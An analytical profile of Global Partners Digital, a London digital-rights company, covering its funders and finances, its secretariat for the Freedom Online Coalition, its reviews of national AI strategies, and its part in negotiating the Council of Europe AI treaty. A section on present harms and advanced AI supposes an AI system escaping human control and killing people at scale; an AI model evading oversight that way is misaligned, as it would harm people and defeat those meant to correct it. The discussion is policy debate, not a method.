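# Global Partners Digital and its work on AI governance

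## What Global Partners Digital is and who pays for it

Global Partners Digital (GPD) is a small company in London that wants governments and businesses to manage digital technology, including artificial intelligence, within international human rights law. It counts itself as part of civil society, the groups outside government and industry. Its staff analyse laws and draft treaties, train officials and campaigners, and speak in negotiations at the United Nations and the Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights body in Strasbourg. GPD says it has supported or worked with more than 50 civil-society organisations in over 30 countries of the Global South. It matters in AI governance mainly because it took part in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and runs the office that serves the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments.

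### The ideas it works with

GPD takes what it calls a human-rights-based approach. This means judging and regulating a technology by the rights and duties already in international human rights law, before anyone writes a law specifically about AI.

Those duties fall first on states. A state that has joined a treaty such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect people's rights in its own conduct and protect them from harm by others, including companies. It may restrict some rights, such as privacy and free expression, but only under a law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than the aim requires. A police force that scans faces in a crowd has to meet that test whether or not its country has an AI law.

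The treaties do not bind companies directly. The main standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Guiding Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by business, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. "Responsibility" is deliberately weaker than "duty". It means what the world expects of a company, which is a legal obligation only where national law makes it one. GPD keeps to this usage. *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (McDonald and Payne, 2024), its submission to a UN commission, refers to states' obligations and companies' responsibilities.

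A company meets its responsibility largely through human rights due diligence, the ongoing process by which a company or public body finds, prevents and accounts for the harm it may do to people's rights. For example, the developer of a hiring system would look for applicants the system might wrongly reject, change the system or withhold it, check whether the change worked, and report the result. The relevant risk is to the applicants, whereas due diligence before a merger concerns risk to the buyer.

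GPD also has views on who should take part in policymaking. In a multilateral process, states negotiate with each other, while a multistakeholder process also gives companies, civil society and technical experts a formal role. The multistakeholder approach became established in internet governance through the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two stages in 2003 and 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where anyone with an interest can join the discussion. A formal role seldom includes a vote, though. McDonald and Payne complain that in the summit's ten-year review in 2015, civil society had six months to organise itself, most consultations took place in New York, and states kept the final say over the text.

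### From Global Partners and Associates to GPD

GPD grew out of an older firm. Its profile *Andrew Puddephatt* describes him as founder and executive director for 13 years of GPD, "previously Global Partners and Associates". Someone else was executive director by October 2017, so his 13 years must have begun well before 2013.

Sources date GPD's beginning to either 2013 or 2017. McDonald and Payne trace its projects on the Internet Governance Forum back to 2013. Endole's *Global Partners Digital Limited*, an entry in a commercial database of British companies, gives 19 January 2017 as the date the present company was formed. The dates are compatible, since a group can work under a name for years before registering a company, and GPD was already leading a coalition of civil-society groups in the 2015 WSIS review.

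The old firm probably split in 2013. *Global Partners Digital*, an entry on the wiki of the British campaign group Open Rights Group, mentions a digital wing and a governance wing at Global Partners. Endole's *Global Partners Governance Practice Limited* gives the incorporation date of a company for the governance side as 8 March 2013. The split is an inference from the names and the date, which fit together.

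The new company started with two directors, Charles Bradley and Lea Kaspar, both listed as executive directors in Companies House's *Global Partners Digital Limited*. Bradley spoke for GPD in October 2017 when it joined the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies and non-governmental groups work together on free expression and privacy. GPD became its 15th non-governmental member, according to Global Network Initiative's *Global Partners Digital Joins GNI* (2017). Bradley resigned on 31 March 2022, leaving Kaspar as sole director. She had come to GPD from the UN Democracy Fund, according to Global Partners Digital's *Lea Kaspar*.

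GPD moved into AI gradually. For the 2015 review, GPD and its research partners mapped fifteen countries' positions on internet questions, and from 2018 it published guides to making national cybersecurity strategies with outside participation. In October 2023, just after an Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto where AI was a priority, Kaspar wrote about the crowded field of AI governance. A year later, McDonald and Payne listed the Council of Europe's AI treaty among GPD's most recent work, alongside UN negotiations on cybercrime and on information security. AI is still only part of GPD's work. It falls under "new and emerging tech", one of four themes, with cybersecurity, online platforms and internet governance.

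### A company with a social purpose

GPD calls itself a "social purpose company" and says the model supports its sustainability and lets it run projects flexibly. British company law has no such category. GPD is a private company limited by shares, like an ordinary small business, and its social purpose is a commitment by the people who run it.

A charity in England and Wales must serve exclusively charitable purposes, has trustees who answer to a regulator, and cannot distribute profits to owners. Even a community interest company, the legal form for social enterprises, must lock most of its assets into its stated purpose. A share company faces neither restriction unless its own articles impose one, and GPD does pay dividends. The figures below come from GPD's financial statements for the years ended 31 March 2022, 2023 and 2024.

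| Year to 31 March | Average staff | Profit | Dividends | Cash at year end | Deferred income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | £457,293 | £75,000 | £579,979 | £514,941 |
| 2023 | 18 | £289,043 | £75,000 | £787,010 | £573,968 |
| 2024 | 17 | £203,580 | £125,000 | £577,003 | £210,087 |

(Deferred income is money that has come in for work still to be done.)

The table does not include the £650,000 that GPD spent in the year to March 2022 to buy back 50 of its 100 shares. The accounts do not name the seller. But Bradley resigned on the last day of that financial year, and the accounts for the next two years name Kaspar as the ultimate controlling party, so GPD most likely bought out Bradley's half.

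Over the three years, GPD made £949,916 in profit and paid £925,000 to its shareholders, most of it in that single purchase. None of this is improper. Owners of small firms often take part of their pay as dividends, and the published accounts leave out directors' salaries, so it is hard to judge from the dividends alone how well anyone is paid. But a surplus on GPD's work can go to its owner, which a charity could not allow. Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry and one of GPD's funders, nevertheless classes GPD as a "not-for-profit organization or charity" in its public record of a grant, *Shaping Inclusive Digital Technology Governance*.

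The accounts also omit turnover, because the law lets small companies keep their income statement private, so an outsider cannot work out GPD's yearly income or what share of it comes from any one source.

### Who pays

GPD publishes a list of "current and past" funders, without amounts or dates. Most are public bodies. They include the foreign ministries of nine countries (Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States), Germany's development agency and a Canadian public research funder. Canada's foreign ministry appears twice, under its current and former names. The Ford Foundation is the only large private foundation listed. The list also includes non-profits such as the Internet Society, Chatham House and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The technology companies are Google and Meta, which is listed as Facebook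 UK, Meta Ireland and Meta Platforms.

The list also omits some past funders, although it is supposed to include them. On an older version of the page, Global Partners Digital named BT, Mozilla, the European Commission, UNESCO, Sweden's aid agency and the Open Technology Fund, an American funder of anti-censorship tools. None of the six is on the current list. Google and Meta were not on the older page, so they either became funders later or were left out of it.

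The amount of one grant is public. Global Affairs Canada committed C$1.5 million to GPD for November 2025 to March 2028. The money is meant to bring civil-society groups from the Global Majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), women's rights groups and others into international negotiations on technology, with work in Brazil, Chile, India, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Part of it is meant to help the governments of the Freedom Online Coalition coordinate.

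That grant began in the year the United States cut its foreign aid, and the cuts hit GPD's field hard. *100 Days of Trump* (Jahangir, 2025) cites a survey in which 71 percent of digital rights organisations in Global Majority countries had already scaled back their programmes. Freedom House, a large American group, lost a State Department grant that covered half the annual budget of its internet freedom report. A South Asian organisation told Human Rights Watch, for *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026), that it had lost 45 percent of its budget.

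How much GPD lost, if anything, is not public. It was exposed to the cuts because the State Department's human rights bureau is on both versions of its list. Its accounts to March 2024 end ten months before the cuts began, and the next set, for the year to March 2025, covers only their first weeks. GPD may have shrunk, since its website named 11 people in September 2026, compared with an average of 17 employees in the year to March 2024. But the website may not list every employee, and deferred income had already dropped by 63 percent in the year to March 2024, so any shrinkage may have started before the cuts and for other reasons.

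### The Freedom Online Coalition

The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) is a group of governments that cooperate on human rights online. It began in The Hague in December 2011 and had 42 members in October 2025, according to Freedom Online Coalition's *Our Mission*. Members share information, issue joint statements and try to agree on positions before UN meetings. A different country takes the chair each year. By 2022 the coalition also had a task force on AI and human rights, made up of officials and people from companies and civil society.

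The Freedom Online Coalition is not a legal entity, and a Support Unit at GPD has done its office work since 2014. The fullest outside account is *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Member governments chose GPD partly because it already worked on digital rights and had State Department money. In 2022 GPD's executive director ran the unit with three dedicated staff. They organised meetings and calls, kept the list of responsible officials in each capital, supported the task forces, maintained the website and gave advice on substance "when appropriate". The contact list is useful because diplomats change posts often and a joint response depends on reaching the right one.

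Member states pay for the unit through voluntary grants, and its budget in 2022 was just over $625,000. Eight countries contributed to the 2022–2023 budget: Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. In 2017 the coalition recognised that such funding was unpredictable and provided for a group to coordinate it, but DFRLab found that the group never started work. It also found that some early participants in the coalition's working groups had gradually stopped taking part because of a lack of resources and clear aims.

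The United States is no longer a member. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump listed the coalition among the organisations the country would leave (Federal Register, 2026), and the United States formally notified Switzerland, the chair for 2026, on 10 February (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). The Support Unit has therefore lost a rich potential funder. In *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, Komaitis (2026) expects the coalition to survive, partly because it has a working support unit, but to carry less weight in disputes where American trade or security policy used to back it.

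### Can it be independent of its funders?

GPD lobbies many of the institutions that pay it. Its list of funders includes nine foreign ministries. Eight of them belong to the governments that financed the Support Unit in 2022–2023, and the ninth is the United Kingdom's, which did not contribute to the unit that year. Some of these ministries may have paid only for secretarial services, while others also pay for advocacy, as Canada does now. The list does not separate the two. GPD says that the unit plays a neutral role, but in 2022 the person in charge of it also led an organisation that was pressing the same governments to change their policies.

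The company funding poses a more familiar problem, because Google and Meta build AI systems and stricter rules on due diligence would cost them money. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a policy group that works on the Global Majority, told Jahangir that company funding weakens civil society's ability to resist, and that the danger grows as other funding becomes scarcer.

GPD says that independence is intrinsic to its identity and that it will "only accept funding which allows us to protect and uphold these values", wording that also appeared on its older funders page. The statement sets no limit on company money and gives no example of a grant that GPD turned down. A wide spread of funders would be a better safeguard than a promise, and GPD may well have one. But the list of twenty funders gives no amounts, so GPD's funding could be spread evenly among them or depend heavily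 on two or three.

GPD could settle much of this by publishing how much each funder gave each year, for which project, and with any conditions. Until it does, the best public evidence is its conduct, above all when it opposed something that a paying government or company wanted. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a good place to look for such cases, because Estonia, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are all on GPD's list and belong to the Council of Europe.

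## How GPD analyses AI policy

GPD bases what it asks of governments on a small body of published analysis. Its main pieces on AI are a review of national AI strategies, a set of five principles, a map of international initiatives and a comparison of institutions the UN might copy. All four apply its human-rights-based approach.

### The review of national strategies

A national AI strategy sets out a government's plans for AI, from research funding to regulation. Canada adopted the first in 2017. Its foreign ministry, one of GPD's funders, later commissioned GPD and Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator to find out how such strategies dealt with human rights.

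*National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) covered 29 states and two regional groups. For the second edition, Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) reviewed every government strategy adopted before 1 March 2021 that they could read in English. Their annex lists 37 governments, plus the EU and the Nordic-Baltic region. They checked whether each strategy referred to human rights, which rights it named, whether it used "ethical" or "human-centric" language instead, and whether it contained concrete steps. They also interviewed seven experts.

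Most strategies mentioned human rights, but usually in passing. All but "a very small number" lacked detail on how the government would protect them, though they were often precise about research money and training. Denmark's was an exception because it tied ethical principles to actions such as a new data ethics council. Fifteen strategies named the right to privacy and fourteen the right to equality, but only four named the right to an effective remedy, which matters most to people an AI system has already harmed.

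The findings are stated more firmly than the evidence supports. There is no figure for the "majority" of strategies that mentioned human rights, and no rule for deciding what counted as a mention. The first edition describes India's strategy as the only one outside Europe to refer to human rights, but the second quotes a passage on human rights from Colombia's 2019 strategy, which the first had also covered. The second edition's section on the gap between words and practice consists only of two paragraphs repeated from the previous section.

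The main finding holds despite these faults, because it does not depend on an exact count and the review quotes many of the strategies at length. The commission does not seem to have made the review favour Canada, since none of the examples of good practice come from Canada's strategy.

### Testing a strategy against the checklist

The review includes a tool for officials drafting a strategy and campaigners judging one. It has 32 criteria under 13 headings, such as research, data, regulation and foreign policy. Under one criterion, a strategy should provide for a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system could affect people's rights, before any public body buys or uses AI. Under another, it should provide for guidance on exporting AI that a buyer might use to violate rights. The tool has no scores or weights.

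GPD took its examples of good practice from strategies that met the criteria. It gives no examples for the seven criteria on AI in companies and government, which include a person's ability to challenge an automated decision and obtain a remedy. This suggests that no government had made those commitments.

The Dutch plan of 2019 is a good test because it was among the strongest. It named four of the five rights in the paper's tally, more than any other strategy. The table compares seven of the criteria with the passages quoted in the paper from the Dutch plan, including a list of seven actions.

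| Criterion | In the Dutch plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: link AI to benefits and risks for human rights | Sets growth and better healthcare beside threats to privacy, non-discrimination and autonomy | Met |
| 1B: make human rights an objective | Puts the protection of human rights in the title of one of its tracks | Met |
| 2B: support research on AI and rights | Studies of decision-making algorithms and facial recognition | Met |
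| 6A: assess the impact on rights before government uses AI | None of the seven actions | Not met |
| 6B: full transparency about government AI | A "transparency lab" and an inquiry into whether to publish algorithms | Partly met |
| 6C and 6D: let people challenge decisions and obtain a remedy | None of the seven actions | Not met |

The Dutch plan mentions human rights often but does less well against the checklist. Five of the seven actions are studies or inquiries, and none provides a remedy, although the plan mentions the right to one.

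But the checklist tests only what a government has written, so a government with no intention of respecting rights can pass by including the right language. Bradley and colleagues cite Russia's strategy as good practice under criterion 1B because it lists the protection of human rights among its basic principles. They also note elsewhere in the review that Freedom House gave Russia 20 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties.

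The criteria also leave out the most capable AI systems. They do not cover whether a government can test a powerful model before its release or stop a company from releasing it. This was a small omission in 2019, but a government writing a strategy in 2026 could ignore the subject and still meet every criterion on the checklist.

### Five principles, and the dispute over ethics

In September 2023 GPD moved from judging policies to proposing its own. Global Partners Digital's *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) contains five principles for regulators. Rules on AI should:

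1. rest on international human rights law;
2. match obligations to the level of risk;
3. promote open and inclusive design and use;
4. require transparency;
5. hold designers and deployers accountable for harm.

GPD drew these from legal research, existing practice and its experience in negotiations, so they are a policy position rather than the findings of a study.

Under the fourth and most specific principle, people should learn when AI contributed to a decision about them, even if a human made the final choice. Developers should disclose how they obtained and labelled their training data, what type of learning algorithm they used, how many parameters the model has, and how they fine-tuned it and tested it before launch. GPD accepts that this costs money, and asks regulators to show small companies how to comply in proportion to their size.

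The second principle is weaker. GPD wants regulators to be able to ban systems that pose an unacceptable threat to human rights, an idea it later developed into red lines. But it leaves risk assessment to the designers, developers and deployers, who know a system best and also gain most from rating it harmless. GPD asks them to share their results with regulators and the public, but does not call for an independent check.

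The first principle puts GPD on one side of a long dispute over whether ethical codes for AI should supplement human rights law or replace it. Many governments and companies have adopted such codes, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. GPD welcomes these codes only as a supplement, and doubts that any new code could match human rights law's standing among governments. Governments that treat ethics as a replacement imply that human rights law does not suit AI, and they may end up with weaker standards that fewer countries accept. Eileen Donahoe, who ran the Stanford incubator, said more bluntly in Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020) that authoritarian-leaning governments, with China in the lead, would love to see the human rights framework thrown out altogether.

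The argument for ethics is that human rights law does not cover everything people worry about. Bradley and colleagues cite a 2020 Harvard study that found eight common themes in statements of AI principles. Privacy and non-discrimination are plainly human rights, but professional responsibility and human control of technology are much less closely related to them. Bradley and colleagues reply that human rights are a minimum standard, and that governments are free to go beyond it.

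This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace human rights law, because a government can require human control of AI without giving up the right to privacy. But it also means that human rights law is an incomplete guide to AI policy. One of the gaps, human control, is central to the debate about advanced AI.

### The map of international initiatives

Because a small organisation cannot follow every negotiation on AI, GPD tried to list them in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (October 2023). GPD counted more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the UN. It sorted them by who led them, what they were supposed to produce, how they approached AI, and how far outsiders could take part.

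Only two initiatives, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act, aimed to set binding rules across borders. Most of the others produced voluntary guidance, reports or events. European and American governments and companies led most of the important initiatives.

GPD also found few real opportunities for outsiders to participate, though it gives examples instead of a count. The British government invited only a handful of civil-society groups to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The G7 published principles for developers of advanced AI three working days after the last deadline for comments, which left almost no time to read the comments. The one positive example GPD gave was the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group that had just added five partners from civil society and other fields.

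GPD concluded that human rights groups should focus on initiatives that could produce binding rules with a wide reach. This is sensible advice for groups short of staff. GPD was already following it, having joined the Council of Europe talks before it published the map.

In December 2025, Global Partners Digital still described the research on the page as last updated in October 2023. It has since changed that date to February 2026 but left the rest of the text unchanged. The page still refers to the British summit as upcoming and to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI as recently announced. GPD may have revised the underlying data, but the published count and conclusions describe 2023.

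### Which institutions should the UN copy?

In December 2023, HLAB-AI published an interim report that proposed seven functions for international AI governance, including scientific assessment, common standards and enforcement, and cited existing institutions as examples. It did not examine how well those institutions worked or how they affected human rights. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) tried to fill that gap four months later in *AI Global Governance*, a study GPD produced with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a frequent co-author.

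They selected seventeen models, nearly all of which HLAB-AI or academics had already suggested. One, a proposed UN advisory service on digital human rights, did not yet exist, so they could judge only sixteen in operation. For each model, they asked which human rights its work helped or harmed. They then looked at how it was run, under ten headings that included transparency, funding, independence, openness to civil society and remedies for people affected by its decisions. The table gives some of the results.

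| Institution | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Independent decisions, open research, no military work | Civil society has no say in decisions |
| The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Informs policy without prescribing it | Most experts come from the Global North; five-year cycles are too slow for AI |
| Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Civil society has a board seat; people can report wrongdoing | The people it serves have no direct voice |
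| The International Atomic Energy Agency | Countries must meet standards to share in the benefits | Promotes nuclear power while guarding against its dangers; slow to respond to the Fukushima accident |
| UN committees that monitor the two main human rights covenants | Predictable and fairly open to civil society | States often fail to comply |

Canales and colleagues favoured CERN as a model for research. They advised against three others: the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering; SWIFT, the banks' messaging network; and the UN's yearly political forum on sustainable development. They based their objection to the Task Force on civil society's experience. Banks that fear breaking its rules sometimes refuse to serve charities and other customers they consider risky.

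The paper does not explain how its ten headings were weighed against each other. It recommends CERN, although civil society has no say in CERN's decisions, and rejects the sustainable development forum, which formally recognises civil-society groups. Effectiveness seems to have counted for more than openness, which is defensible but surprising from two organisations that demand openness elsewhere. They worked quickly, from public documents and a few interviews, and labelled the paper a draft.

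They mainly proposed reducing HLAB-AI's seven functions to four and putting them in order. The UN would start with scientific assessment and risk monitoring, then coordinate standards based on human rights. Access to data and computing power would come third, because spreading AI before anyone monitors its risks could do harm. Accountability, including enforcement, remedies and rapid response to emergencies, would come last because governments were furthest from agreeing on it. They also urged the UN to carry out a human rights impact assessment before creating any new body.

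HLAB-AI's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and partly fits this order. HLAB-AI recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments, and did not propose an agency with enforcement powers. But it also recommended a global fund and a network to build poorer countries' AI capacity, without requiring risk monitoring to come first.

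The overlap is poor evidence of influence. HLAB-AI had included scientific assessment in its interim report before GPD and ECNL began writing their study, and in May 2023 an article in *Nature* had called for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to study digital technology. At most, the study added support for an idea that was already popular.

### Is human rights law too vague for engineers?

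GPD admits in its 2023 principles that human rights protections are "often broadly worded" and hard to apply to new technology. For example, the developer of a system that ranks job applicants could aim to select the same share of men and women. Another option is equal error rates, where the system rejects qualified men at the same rate as qualified women, and accepts unqualified men at the same rate as unqualified women. If the share of qualified applicants differs between men and women, no useful system can do both, and the right to non-discrimination does not specify which the developer should choose.

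The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha takes up this complaint in *Beyond a Human Rights-based Approach to AI Governance* (2020). She disagrees that human rights are too abstract to guide AI policy, but argues that they will achieve little until governments turn them into specific legal rules and enforce them.

GPD's position is close to Smuha's but more cautious, because it supports new AI-specific obligations only where existing law gives too little protection. Its list of disclosures for developers is the kind of rule Smuha has in mind, since an engineer can follow it without reading a treaty.

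Human rights law is clearer about whether to use a system at all, because it has tests for restricting a right. Donahoe illustrated these tests for Stanford HAI with phone apps that traced people's contacts during the coronavirus pandemic. Many people would accept such an app if it only helped to slow the virus, but would object if the police or immigration officials received the data. The tests distinguish well between these two cases, but they help much less with designing the app, for which the details have to come from regulations and technical standards.

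### Present harms and advanced AI

GPD's analysis of the most advanced AI has become outdated. In 2021, Bradley and colleagues called artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any mental work a human can, "speculative", and wrote that most AI could perform only one task or a few. GPD used the same word in 2023 and thought AI was unlikely to lead to either utopia or apocalypse. Its map of initiatives noted that some people used "safety" to mean keeping control of advanced systems, while others meant preventing harms such as discrimination and surveillance. GPD said the second meaning was closer to how technology regulation normally uses the word. The Global Digital Rights Coalition, an alliance that includes GPD, took a similar position in 2026 when it asked the UN to look beyond "AI safety".

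There is a good case for putting present harms first. A false match by a facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest, and an automated decision at a border can deny someone asylum. These harms have identifiable victims, and laws already prohibit many of them. Regulators can study what went wrong and check whether a new rule helps. Time at summits is limited, and debating future catastrophe can leave too little of it for these victims, especially when AI companies attend and most human rights groups do not. Work on present harms also produces audits, disclosure rules and experienced regulators, which would help against larger dangers.

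People who fear a loss of control reply that some harms cannot be corrected afterwards. Human rights law relies heavily on remedies, such as freeing a prisoner or awarding compensation. No court could do much for the victims if an AI system escaped human control and killed people on a large scale. They therefore think a small chance of this justifies acting now, before there are any victims to study.

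Progress in AI has strengthened that reply. By late 2026 AI systems could handle a very wide range of tasks, work for hours with little supervision and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. This makes "speculative" a weaker reason for setting the danger aside than it was in 2021, though it does not prove that people will lose control of AI.

GPD could take the danger seriously without abandoning its approach, since states' duty to protect the right to life covers foreseeable catastrophes as well as faulty medical devices. Canales and colleagues had moved some way in this direction by 2024. They proposed risk monitoring as one of the UN's first tasks and wanted any new body to be able to react quickly to an AI equivalent of Fukushima. Yet they left emergency response to the last of their four stages, once governments had reached more agreement. Anyone worried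 about losing control of AI would want to reverse that order, so that the response is in place before an emergency happens.

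## The Council of Europe treaty, the OECD and technical standards

GPD's best-documented work on AI is on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, which covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Between 2019 and 2021, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text and finished in March 2024. The treaty opened for signature that September.

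The treaty creates no new human rights. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a government that joins must make sure that people who develop and use AI respect the rights it has already promised to protect. It must have measures in several areas, including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have enough information to contest its decisions, and there must be an authority they can complain to. Most of the treaty's articles let each government choose its measures.

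### A seat without a vote

On 20 April 2021, Global Partners Digital (2021) applied to observe CAHAI, which had about eight months left. It offered its experience of AI policy, its links with the 19 Council of Europe governments that then belonged to the FOC, and its contacts with civil-society groups in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. It also said it had advised large technology companies on particular uses of AI. The application succeeded. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists GPD among the groups that moved from CAHAI to CAI as observers.

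Observers could attend and speak at CAI's meetings, but not vote. They also had no access to the group that drafted the text, which only potential signatories could join, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), based partly on interviews with people involved, reports that officials wanted to work quickly and speak candidly after a series of leaks. CAI sent observers drafts but gave them little time to comment. Civil-society groups often had to repeat their written comments aloud in plenary meetings to make sure governments had noted them.

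According to Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), GPD argued its case in the plenaries and helped draft joint statements, which it signed. GPD signed an open letter against exemptions for companies and national security, reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

GPD also tried to bring in groups that had no seat in the talks. *The Council of Europe's AI Treaty* (2023), which it wrote with organisations from Brazil, Colombia, Georgia and Nigeria, pointed out that nearly everyone in the talks came from Europe or North America, although CAI wanted a treaty for the whole world. Argentina, Peru and Uruguay joined in the remaining five months, but no African or South-East Asian government did. GPD can take little credit for the three that joined, because the article mentioned that some Global Majority states would probably join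 soon.

### What GPD asked for and what it got

GPD set out its early demands in *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), its reply to a CAHAI survey. It wanted binding rules on human rights impact assessments, effective remedies, and a way to restrict uses of AI whose risks could not be reduced enough. It also suggested a committee to evaluate how states carried out the treaty.

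The final treaty includes a duty to assess risks, a chapter on remedies and a Conference of the Parties, where member governments will review progress. Other Council of Europe treaties have similar bodies, so GPD's suggestion of a conference was not new. The table covers the points on which GPD and its allies faced more resistance.

| Demand | Final treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover companies and public bodies equally | Full rules for public bodies and their contractors; each state chooses how to deal with other companies | Partly met |
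| No blanket exemption for national security | States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, but other international law still applies | Mostly not met |
| Red lines, meaning outright bans on certain AI systems or uses | Each state must assess whether it needs bans; the treaty requires none | Not met |
| Separate provisions on labour, health and the environment | Mentions in the preamble and a few words elsewhere | Not met |
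| Put international human rights law above national law | States must respect obligations under both | Partly met |

The last row shows the closest match between a GPD objection and a change in the treaty's wording. In October 2023, GPD and its four partners objected to a draft article that referred to human rights obligations under international law "or" domestic law. They feared that a government could use a weak national law to avoid its international obligations. The final version refers to international law "and" domestic law. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that mentioning domestic law does not excuse states from their international obligations. Other civil-society groups had made the same demand, so the change may not be due to GPD. The article on remedies still defers to each country's legal system.

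GPD had less success in getting red lines. Under Article 16, each government decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and must consider a ban or moratorium on those uses. GPD predicted that protection would therefore vary between countries. For example, the EU's AI Act bans social scoring, but treaty members outside the EU could allow it.

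The national security exemption is narrower than some campaigners feared. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But the treaty has no test for what counts as a national security interest, and it excludes national defence altogether.

GPD did not include another exemption, for research and development, in its 2024 list of complaints. The treaty does not apply to AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is therefore unclear how far the treaty applies to a laboratory building a very powerful model, where people worried about losing control of AI would most want oversight.

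### How a state chooses its rules for companies

The most contentious issue was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The compromise in Article 3 works as follows:

1. Every state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A firm that checks benefit claims for a ministry falls under this rule.
2. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.
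3. When it signs or ratifies, the state declares how it will do this. It can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies, or take "other appropriate measures".
4. It can change that declaration at any time.
5. It must report on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

The second option in step 3 is the weak point because the explanatory report allows voluntary measures and does not necessarily require new legislation. For example, if a private employer uses AI to reject job applicants, one state could comply with the treaty by giving applicants a legal right to contest the decision, and another by encouraging employers to follow a code of conduct.

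Even so, the treaty requires all members to address the risks companies create and to explain their approach publicly. GPD called this better than leaving companies out, but still unsatisfactory.

### Which governments GPD opposed

The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, insisted on leaving companies out of the treaty by default. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators said they could not sign otherwise. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let states opt out. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then claim an exemption. The EU insisted on leaving national security out.

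GPD was therefore closer to the EU on companies and to the United States on national security. These positions bear on its independence, since the American and Canadian governments had both funded it. GPD opposed their position on companies, and in April 2024 it publicly named the United States as the main government behind that position. It also argued for covering companies even though Meta, another funder, took part in the talks as an observer.

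This is good evidence that GPD will disagree with its funders, but not that it will accept serious consequences for doing so. It had funders on both sides of each dispute, so it could not have pleased them all. It also argued its case alongside many other organisations, which made retaliation against GPD alone less likely.

Hoxtell concludes that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Government officials credited civil society with changing some negotiating positions and some of the wording, especially in the explanatory report. Hoxtell counts the duty to assess risks and the reminder that national security work must respect international law among civil society's gains. These gains were collective, and GPD's share cannot be reliably separated from that of Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and the others.

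### How good is the treaty?

GPD described itself as "cautiously optimistic". It thought agreed international rules were worth having despite the gaps, and that civil society could still improve the results by pressing governments to apply the treaty broadly.

Others were more critical. Shortly before the talks ended, AlgorithmWatch warned that governments could cite national security to avoid restrictions on face recognition in public, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the EU's data protection supervisor was worried about the draft's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, "warmly welcomed" the finished draft but regretted that companies did not face the same rules as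 public bodies.

According to Hoxtell, flexible rules made the treaty easier to sign and less likely to become outdated, but also less effective. This trade-off explains why views of the treaty differ so much. GPD's optimism therefore depended heavily on many governments joining and then choosing strong measures.

### Two years on

The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty can take effect no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot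 be in force before 2027.

The signatories include Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Uruguay and the United States. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump. If it never ratifies, the EU and others will have accepted weaker rules on companies to win over a country that is not bound by the treaty.

Only three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, the EU will do the same through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". GPD had urged campaigners to press for direct application. Neither Norway's decision nor the EU's is good evidence that later campaigning worked, because the EU had favoured this approach throughout the talks and Norway announced its choice on the day the treaty opened for signature.

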